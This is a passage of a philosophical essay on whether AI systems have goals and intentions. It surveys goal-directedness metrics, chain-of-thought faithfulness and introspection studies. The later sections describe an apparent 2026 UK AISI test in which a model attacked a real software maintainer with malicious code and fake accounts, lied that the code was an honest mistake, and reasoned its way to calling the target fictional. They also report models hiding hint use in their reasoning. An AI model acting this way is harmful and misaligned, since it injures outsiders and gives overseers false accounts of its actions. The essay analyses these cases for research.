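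The test works only if an experimenter can fix an outcome and leave everything else unchanged. That is fairly easy in a video game, where researchers can move a coin without telling the agent anything. In a conversation, they can only tell the model that the outcome is secure, which may also change its other beliefs or how it weighs its goals. The ambulance result is open to the same doubt. Perhaps GPT-4 had been trying to get the man to call for help, or perhaps the new sentence only made advice about aspirin a more typical response.

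### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

The behavioural test gives a yes-or-no answer, but most systems pursue goals with varying consistency. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) proposed a score instead in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. Following Dennett, they count a system as directed at a goal to the extent that the goal helps predict what the system does.

In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a short corridor, with cheese at the left or right end. It goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. If we assumed that every mouse that wants cheese goes straight to it, we would have to say that this one does not want it. So MacDermott and colleagues consider a whole range of model mice, from one that always runs away from the cheese, through one that moves at random, to one that always runs towards it. Each is as random as it can be, given how often it succeeds. They pick the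 model that best predicts the real mouse and compare its predictions with pure guesswork:

MEG = max E[Σ (log p(action) − log(1/n))]

MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness". p(action) is the probability that a model gives to what the mouse actually does, and n is the number of actions open to it. The sum runs over the mouse's decisions, E averages over its actual behaviour, and "max" selects the best model. The best model here gives a probability of 0.8 to the mouse going towards the cheese. With natural logarithms, the first term averages 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or about −0.50, and the second is log ½, or about −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0.

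A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because the score measures how much the cheese matters to what the mouse does, not whether the mouse seeks or avoids it. But MacDermott and colleagues note that one could add a minus sign for systems that do worse than chance. The score is zero for any outcome that the system cannot affect.

If nobody knows a system's goal, one can calculate the score for many possible goals and take the highest. MacDermott and colleagues tried this on a small simulated grid, where an agent had to reach a goal area without being blown off a cliff. Both the score for the stated goal and the highest score fell towards zero when they made the agent act more randomly, as one would hope. They then widened the goal area from one square to as many as four and tested agents that played perfectly. The score for the stated goal fell, because an easy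 success is weaker evidence of aiming at something. But the highest score remained high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so behaved exactly like an agent that cared only about those squares.

MacDermott and colleagues also point out that the choice of possible goals matters a great deal. Any system that follows a fixed rule gets the top score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so it would be pointless to score a language model on the goal of producing the text it produces. The researcher has to name further outcomes that the text might bring about, and if she names the wrong ones, a system with a definite goal may get a low score.

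### Can it, and does it try?

A system can fail to reach a goal because it is not trying or because it is not able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by asking how much of its ability a model uses on a task:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is the result it would get if it made full use of its abilities. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can out of two blocks. If random choices give 15 cm on average, full use of its abilities would give 17 cm, and its towers average 16 cm, it scores ½. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does its best.

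To estimate R*, Everitt and colleagues tested the parts of each task separately. In the tower task, the blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model could measure them any number of times, but each measurement had a small error. They first asked the model only to find the height of one block. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured every block that carefully.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially on tasks that began with measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when the measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and continued without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. The models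 ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about a model. Gemini 2.0 Flash did somewhat better when told to "really go for it", but it still didn't make full use of its abilities.

These models are now well out of date, so the ranking is mostly of historical interest. The distinction between ability and effort is still useful, but it is not quite enough to establish what a model's goals are. Everitt and colleagues measured progress only towards the goal in the prompt, and they acknowledge that developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish quickly. A model that measures each block once may be slacking, or it may be making a sensible compromise between a tall tower and a short answer. Either description could also fit a carpenter who measures once because she wants to get home.

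A model can also go wrong because it is mistaken about its surroundings. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for such mistakes in the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model. The model saw a whole grid laid out as text and had to find its way to a goal square. The researchers trained a much smaller network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. This network got about 70% of the squares right and usually placed the model and its goal close to their true positions.

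Arghal and colleagues then found that, on average, about 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the reconstructed grid. This suggests that the model was often following a faulty map to the goal. But it had only four moves to choose from, so some of its wrong moves would have fitted a faulty map by chance. The researchers also couldn't show that the model was *using* the map. When they altered single layers of its internal activity at the points where they had read off the map, its moves did not change. Altering every layer at once at certain places in the text did change them, so something in that activity affects the model's moves, but the researchers have not yet found out what.

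Some grids also contained a key. When the model needed it to open a door, it fetched the key every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. It is hard to say whether it *intended* to get the useless key. One could apply Ward and colleagues' test by giving the model the key at the start and seeing whether it still went out of its way. A model that intended to get the key would stop making detours, but so would one that was merely distracted by the sight of a key, because there would no longer be a key to see.

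### Several goals, one behaviour

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that such difficulties affect every attempt to measure goals. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese at all, or just to stop being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. A tennis player may be trying to win, or to win by a certain margin. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no general method can separate a goal from a slightly more detailed version of it. Looking inside the system does not help, they say, because we would still have to decide which goal an internal state stands for. They conclude that a score only measures how well a formal model fits the system, and that we cannot measure goal-directedness objectively.

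The examples are good, but they don't support such a strong conclusion. An experimenter can swap the cheese for another piece, or for bread, and see what the mouse does. She may eventually reach a distinction that makes no difference to the mouse's behaviour in any situation. There may then be nothing more to find out, just as there may be no answer to whether a dog thinks of the tree it is barking up as the oldest. This makes the mouse's goal somewhat indeterminate, but it doesn't follow that "getting cheese" describes the goal no better than "taking a nap".

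Another of their examples is more damaging to the score. Suppose that the maze contains no cheese. By MacDermott and colleagues' theorem, the mouse then scores zero for the goal of getting cheese, since nothing it does can affect whether it gets any. That seems right for a mouse that is wandering about, but a mouse that searches every corner also scores zero. Neither paper mentions Anscombe, but her third mark of intentional objects explains the problem. The object of an intention need not exist, but the score measures only effects on the actual world. Ward and colleagues' first definition avoids the problem because it uses the agent's beliefs. A mouse that thinks there is cheese round the corner can intend to get it, but applying the definition requires finding out what the mouse thinks.

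The goals of language models are particularly hard to identify. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain that testing a detector for deliberate deception by AI systems requires some examples that are definitely deceptive and others that are definitely honest. To label an example, one must know what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve. Smith and colleagues think that for current models these questions are hard at best and may have no determinate answer.

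Suppose a model tells an engineer that a bridge is safe when it is not. The model may believe that the bridge is unsafe and want to mislead her. It may want to inform her, but believe that the bridge is safe because of something in the prompt. Or it may be playing a part in what it takes to be a story. All three combinations of belief and goal fit what it said equally well. When we watch a cat near a bird, we can usually see where the bird is and which way the cat is looking, so we have some idea of what the cat knows before we ask what it wants. With a model in a short conversation, we often have to guess both its beliefs and its goals from the same few lines of text.

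A model might also have neither the belief nor the goal. Smith and colleagues mention a model that researchers trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice. It may just have learned to respond to her name that way, without trying to make her believe anything. They compare it to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then runs out to play. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably only learned that whining opens doors. Smith and colleagues recommend testing models in a similar way, by changing what a model has been told and watching what else changes. This is sensible, though the explosives example shows that such changes can be hard to interpret.

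In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compare research on whether AI systems "scheme" with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argue that the ape researchers relied too much on anecdotes, lacked a clear theory and were too ready to see human traits in their subjects, and that AI researchers risk doing the same.

### Do language models intend anything?

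Someone could accept all these measurements and still deny that a language model intends anything. Whether they should depends partly on what they think an intention requires beyond the right sort of behaviour.

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) describes *interpretationism* as the view that, roughly, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them and is rational explains its behaviour well. This hypothesis helps us understand people but not apples. The paper argues that when a language model invents a name and uses it to refer to something, we can explain this more easily by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to the model than by describing how its makers built it. For an interpretationist, the paper argues, this is direct evidence that the model has them. A full description of the machinery would not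 count against this conclusion, any more than a full description of a person's brain would show that she had no intentions.

The strength of the argument depends on how good the explanation is. If we say that GPT-4 hinted at a yellow fruit because it intended to make the user say "banana", we can also predict that it will stop hinting when he says it, and it does. But the C-4 example shows how quickly such explanations can become unclear. An interpretationist can accept this and say that language models have some intentions, but that in other cases it is indeterminate what they intend.

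Other philosophers ask what goes on inside the model. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have internal representations of the world and whether they have dispositions to act. They argue that the models meet key conditions set by each of the main theories of representation.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reach the opposite conclusion about intentions. Their main argument is about meaning. When someone says that a bat is stuck in the window, her intention determines whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Language models have no such intentions, so their words mean nothing. Only the claim about intentions matters here, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for it:

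- **Encoding.** A model works with numbers that stand for pieces of text, and "bat" gets the same numbers whichever kind of bat is in question.
- **Training.** A model learns to predict the next piece of text. If it intends anything, it intends to predict that.
- **Randomness.** A model picks each piece of text partly at random, so it may answer the same question in inconsistent ways. A person who gives directions to a station may choose her words freely, but all the words she considers would express the same belief.

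The point about encoding is true of the numbers that go *into* a model. But as the model processes a sentence, it adjusts the numbers for each word to fit the words around it, so "bat" soon has different numbers in a sentence about caves than in one about cricket. This does not show that the model means anything by the word, but it removes one reason to think it couldn't.

The point about training seems mistaken, because a system need not pursue what it was trained to do. The first CoinRun agent was rewarded for collecting coins, but it ended up running to the end of the level and ignoring them. Likewise, training a language model to predict text does not establish that prediction is the only thing it could intend. Its behaviour could show that it has some other aim, or none.

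Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, also discusses randomness. Keshet argues that language models are not morally responsible for what they produce:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does.
2. Such an agent must have states that are about something *for the agent itself*, and must be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that responsibility requires.
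4. Language models have neither such states nor this ability, and so lack free will in this sense.
5. So they are not morally responsible.

Keshet is surely right that picking words at random is not choosing them. But this doesn't show that a model makes no choices, since a person might also toss a coin to pick between two routes home. Keshet's argument depends mostly on the claim that a model's states are about something only for the people who interpret them. Keshet compares the model to a thermometer that reads 22°C. The reading is about the temperature because we use it that way, and if it is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but hasn't made a mistake. Keshet gives Dennett the same reply, that treating a system *as if* it had beliefs helps us predict it but doesn't show that the beliefs mean anything to the system.

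An interpretationist will ask what more it would take for a system's words to mean something to it. Keshet answers that the system would need contact with the world through senses and a body, and would have to stand by what it says. A model may declare that one ought to keep promises and later argue for breaking them, without treating either statement as binding. Many conversations with language models are like this, which is a good reason not to hold the models responsible, but less clearly a reason to deny that they have intentions. Keshet does not discuss Anscombe, but on Anscombe's account a cat intends to catch a bird, even though nobody expects the cat to stand by its decision or blames it for changing its mind.

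## When an AI system says why it acted

Unlike a cat, a language model can answer when someone asks why it did something. If a user asked GPT-4 why it kept hinting at a yellow fruit, it could reply that it wanted the user to say "banana", which is the sort of answer Anscombe's question "Why?" calls for. But a model trained on so much human writing can supply a sensible reason for almost anything, whether or not that reason influenced what it did. Its answer is evidence of an intention only if the answer depends on what the model was actually doing, or if what the model does next depends on the answer.

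People also give plausible answers that are wrong, and it would be unfair to hold a model to a standard that people don't meet.

### What shoppers say about stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking 52 passers-by in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but 40% of people chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. Asked for their reasons, people mentioned features such as the knit. Nobody mentioned the position, and nearly everybody denied that it could have made a difference. In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", which made them more likely to answer "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. They said they chose it because it was the best-known brand, or because they liked the box.

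Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the causes of their judgements and instead give whatever reason seems likely to them. This is why onlookers who hear about the situation tend to offer the same explanations.

This damages Anscombe's account less than one might expect. The position of the stockings influenced the shopper, but it was not her *reason* for choosing them, and her reason is what someone asking "Why?" wants to know. She was wrong about the knit and about what had swayed her, but presumably right that she was trying to pick the best pair. If someone had shown her a hole in the pair she chose, she would have picked another. A more serious error is to be wrong about what one is after. A man who says he visits his rich aunt out of affection may be making this error, and to find out we have to watch what he does when she loses her money.

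### Hints that go unmentioned

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether this reasoning mentions what changed the answer. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and used six kinds of hint. In one kind, the user remarked that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. In another, the prompt included a note that the model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answer.

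The researchers then picked out the questions on which the hint had made the model switch to the suggested answer. Claude mentioned the hint in its reasoning in about 25% of these cases, and R1 did so in 39%. Claude's reasoning was on average longer when it left the hint out, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. The researchers also trained a model in six settings that rewarded it for choosing a wrong answer that a hint pointed to. It learned to do so more than 99% of the time, but in five of the settings it mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of cases.

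Like the shoppers, these models were influenced by something their explanations left out. But an expert's opinion, unlike an item's place on a table, can be a good reason for an answer, and the opinion was given to the model in words. We can't tell from the results whether the model relied on the hint as a reason and omitted it, or whether the hint influenced the answer without being a reason for it. Either way, the written reasoning was usually not a full account of why the model answered as it did.

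Written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model can't do without it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When its researchers made the hints so complicated that a model had to work through them in writing to use them, the reasoning nearly always showed that the model had used them. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then let the model finish. The final answer often changed on some tasks and hardly ever changed on others.

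A good way to test whether a list guides an action is to change the list and see whether the action changes. If someone secretly changes "butter" to "jam" on a shopper's list and he still comes home with butter, he wasn't shopping from the list.

### Carrying the one

Researchers can sometimes compare a model's explanation with what happened inside it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku works out 36 + 59. They built a more readable stand-in for parts of the network, traced how its features affected one another, and checked the result by suppressing features in the original model.

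The researchers found two processes running side by side. One estimated roughly how large the total was, and the other worked out only its last digit, from the fact that one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. Together these determine the answer. For example, if the total is between 88 and 97 and ends in 5, it has to be 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it said that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school and not the one the researchers had found.

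A person who says "I carried the 1" is reporting a step she took to get the answer. She could normally have stopped halfway and told us what she was carrying. She doesn't know how her brain adds, and the man at the pump knows nothing about his nerve fibres, but neither claims to. The model took no such step, so its sentence is false as an account of how it added, even though it correctly describes how to add. The model could have made the sentence true by writing out the sum, since each digit on the page would then have been available for the next step.

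But written steps can be misleading too. In another example from the same research, a user asked the model to check a calculation involving the cosine of a large number, and said he had got 4. The model couldn't work out the cosine. The tracing showed that it started from the user's 4 and worked backwards to an intermediate value that would lead there. The written steps looked like an ordinary calculation that happened to confirm the user's answer.

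### "Did you mean to say that?"

The experiment closest to Anscombe's subject is in Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic published in October 2025. Lindsey asked a model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, for example one about a painting hanging crookedly on a wall. He then inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply, as if the model had produced it, and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually said it was an accident and suggested a word that had more to do with paintings.

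Lindsey then repeated the conversation with one change. He had recorded the pattern of internal activity that goes with the concept of bread, and he added it to the model's activity *before* the word appeared. The model was then more likely to say that it had meant to say "bread", and it sometimes invented a reason. Adding the pattern for an unrelated concept did not have this effect.

The words in the conversation were the same both times, so the model's answer can't have depended on the words alone. Lindsey's explanation is that the model checks what it seems to have said against a trace of what it was going to say. If so, "I didn't mean to say that" would be based on that trace rather than just being a plausible thing to say. But the planted pattern may instead have changed how the model read the sentence about the painting, as if bread had already come up. In that case, the model was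 judging whether "bread" was a suitable reply, not consulting an earlier plan.

Even on Lindsey's reading, the trace is not an intention. The model's output described the word as its own because a matching concept was present. That description was false, since Lindsey had inserted both the word and the concept. The concept of bread can be present in a model that was not about to output "bread", just as a mental image doesn't settle what a person intends. People make a similar mistake. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then handed them the photograph they had rejected. Most didn't notice, and many explained why they had preferred it.

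The effect is also unreliable. In a related experiment, Lindsey planted a concept and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models he tested, noticed and named the concept only about 20% of the time, even when he planted it at the best place and strength. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials in which he planted nothing. So when the model reported a planted concept, the report was good evidence, but its failure to report one was only weak evidence that nothing had been planted.

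### The test that reached a real person

These experiments all concern single words or short answers. In July 2026, a much longer series of actions raised the same question. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well they could break into a simulated computer network and retrieve protected data. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes the test conditions as deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of its 43 runs, one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

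In the worst of these runs, the model first tried permitted methods and failed. It then submitted malicious code to a real software project, whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, and created fake accounts to press for the code to be accepted. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) recounts that an outsider warned that the code was malicious. The model called the code an honest mistake, appeared to correct it, and then tried to add the malicious code again. The maintainer never accepted it, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

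The model wrote down much of its reasoning as it worked. It called the people it was targeting "personas", meaning characters the test's designers had made up. But iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes another passage in which the model wrote that the website hosting the project was more likely "genuinely real". When the institute first disclosed the incident, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the institute's researchers did not yet know how far the model had believed the scenario was fictional.

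To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the task from just before the model submitted the code. In long tasks, a summary of the work so far replaces the full record. The researchers removed misleading words such as "persona" from this summary and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They either let the model continue, with simulated responses so that nobody could be harmed, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

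With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. With all 16, it still carried on attacking in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it carried on in 3 runs out of 25. ("Carrying on" included preparing an attack as well as attempting one.)

There are at least six descriptions under which the model might have intended what it did, and the evidence differs for each:

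- **Retrieving the protected data.** This was the task, and nearly everything the model did makes sense as a way of completing it. A more direct test would be to hand it the data and see whether it then left the maintainer alone, but these replays varied only what the model knew about its target.
- **Getting malicious code accepted.** The evidence for this is strong, because the model disguised the code and tried again when someone objected. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver such code to an outsider 60% of the time. When it didn't, its reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles.
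- **Deceiving the maintainer.** The model changed its story after somebody noticed what was wrong with the code. Smith and colleagues call deception *tactical* when someone acts because of the effect on another's state of mind, as a poker player does in bluffing. A fixed habit of saying reassuring things would explain the change of story less well.
- **Attacking an invented character.** This is how the model itself often described what it was doing. But if it had mattered to the model that the maintainer was invented, evidence that the maintainer was real should have made it stop, and 16 pieces of such evidence did not.
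- **Harming a real person.** When asked, the model often said that the attack would do this. Nothing suggests that the harm was what it was after, since an invented maintainer would have served its purpose just as well.
- **Breaking the rules of the test.** The explicit prohibition stopped it in 22 runs out of 25, so it was hardly attacking *in order to* break rules. The other three runs suggest that a rule did not always outweigh the task.

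The fourth and fifth descriptions are the difficult ones. Once Anscombe's hunter accepts that the dark patch is his father's hat, he can no longer say that he is aiming at a stag. If Mythos 5 accepted that the maintainer was real, then deceiving a real person was its means of getting the data. By the rule Anscombe applies in §25, it could not disown that intention by calling the person a persona. If it didn't accept that the maintainer was real, it was mistaken, though the mistake is suspicious.

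Järviniemi and colleagues give good grounds for suspicion. They identified 15 bad arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. In 17%, it argued that a proper test would never authorise an attack on a stranger, so the maintainer could not be a stranger. This argument uses a good reason not to attack someone as a reason to think the attack is allowed.

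Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning". They think the motive is probably to complete the task, but admit that their evidence is indirect. Less capable models from the same company gave fewer bad arguments, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. The pattern resembles the cosine calculation, where the model began with the answer it was supposed to reach and filled in the steps. It also resembles what the man at the pump does when he tells himself that he is only earning his living.

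The model's own words are therefore poor evidence of what its target was meant to be, and of whether it was entitled to use the means it chose. But its reasoning about how to disguise the code matched what it then did, so what it said was a good guide to the means themselves.

### Does the answer bear on what happens next?

When the woman upstairs says she is looking for a manual, we know what to expect of her next, even if she is wrong about what made her think of the manual. So asking people what they are doing can still be useful, despite Nisbett and Wilson's results. In Anscombe's terms, such an answer can express practical knowledge.

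Mythos 5 seems to fail this test badly, since it would say that an attack would harm a real person yet carry it out. Of the seven models in the main comparison, only Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this mismatch. The result depends partly on the question's wording. When the question was simply whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5 and two other Claude models clearly attacked someone they had described as real.

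The researchers resumed the task in some runs and asked their questions in others, so the model that attacked had not first said that attacking would be harmful, though it would have said so *if asked*. Similarly, someone busy with a difficult job may do something he would call wrong if anyone raised it, and raising it may be enough to stop him. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that included an attack contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm. Mismatches like this are therefore more like never having considered the matter than like breaking one's word.

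Some evidence suggests that considering it helps. XenoSpectrum reports that attacks were less likely when the model recognised the harm early, but that the model almost never stopped once it had begun an attack. The replays also support this. When Järviniemi and colleagues questioned Mythos 5 after each step, it said more often as the task went on that the maintainer was simulated, although it had learned nothing to support this. By then, its answers seem to have been following its conduct rather than guiding it.

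Asking a model afterwards why it acted has another weakness. The model reads the record and explains it, and another model with the same record might explain it just as well. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were in much the same position as the onlookers. To show that a model can add something to the record, we would have to show that it predicts its own behaviour better than others can. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) found such an advantage on simple tasks. After training, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, even when the other models had trained on examples of that behaviour. The advantage disappeared on more complex tasks.

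Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that no result of this kind could be enough. A model's reports may be reliable, but on Fenoglio's view they are not *commitments*, because committing oneself means belonging to a practice in which others can challenge what one says and one bears the consequences. Fenoglio adds that no behaviour could show that a model makes commitments, since that depends on its standing among other speakers rather than on what it can do.

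This is a good reason not to treat a model's "I promise" as a promise. It matters less for finding out what a model is doing, because a statement can guide conduct even if nobody has a right to complain when it doesn't. If an agent writes down a plan to fix three faults in a program and the plan stays in its record, we can change an item and see whether its work changes too. If it does, the plan is guiding the work as a shopping list guides a shopper. The same words don't guide anything when a model produces them in a fresh conversation, with no record of the task and nothing more to do.

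The reasons that models give for *not* acting can also be tested. If a model says it left a project alone because it couldn't create an account, we would expect it to attack when creating one is easy. If it says it held back because the attack would harm someone, we would expect it to hold back even when creating an account is easy. In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mainly gave the first kind of reason, while the newer Claude models mainly gave the second. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's own replays, while three other models did so in between 0% and 13%.

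The better-behaved models' reasoning suggests that they held back because they cared about harm, but they also suspected a test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI says it can't rule out that the models were careful because they thought they were being tested. As with the man who visits his aunt, "It would harm someone" may be the whole reason or only the respectable part of it. To find out, we would have to see what these models do when they don't suspect a test.

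By the time each replay began, Mythos 5 had already taken some action against the maintainer. A person who stopped because she realised she was deceiving a real stranger would normally try to undo what she had done, or at least warn him, but the models that stopped typically left the earlier action in place.
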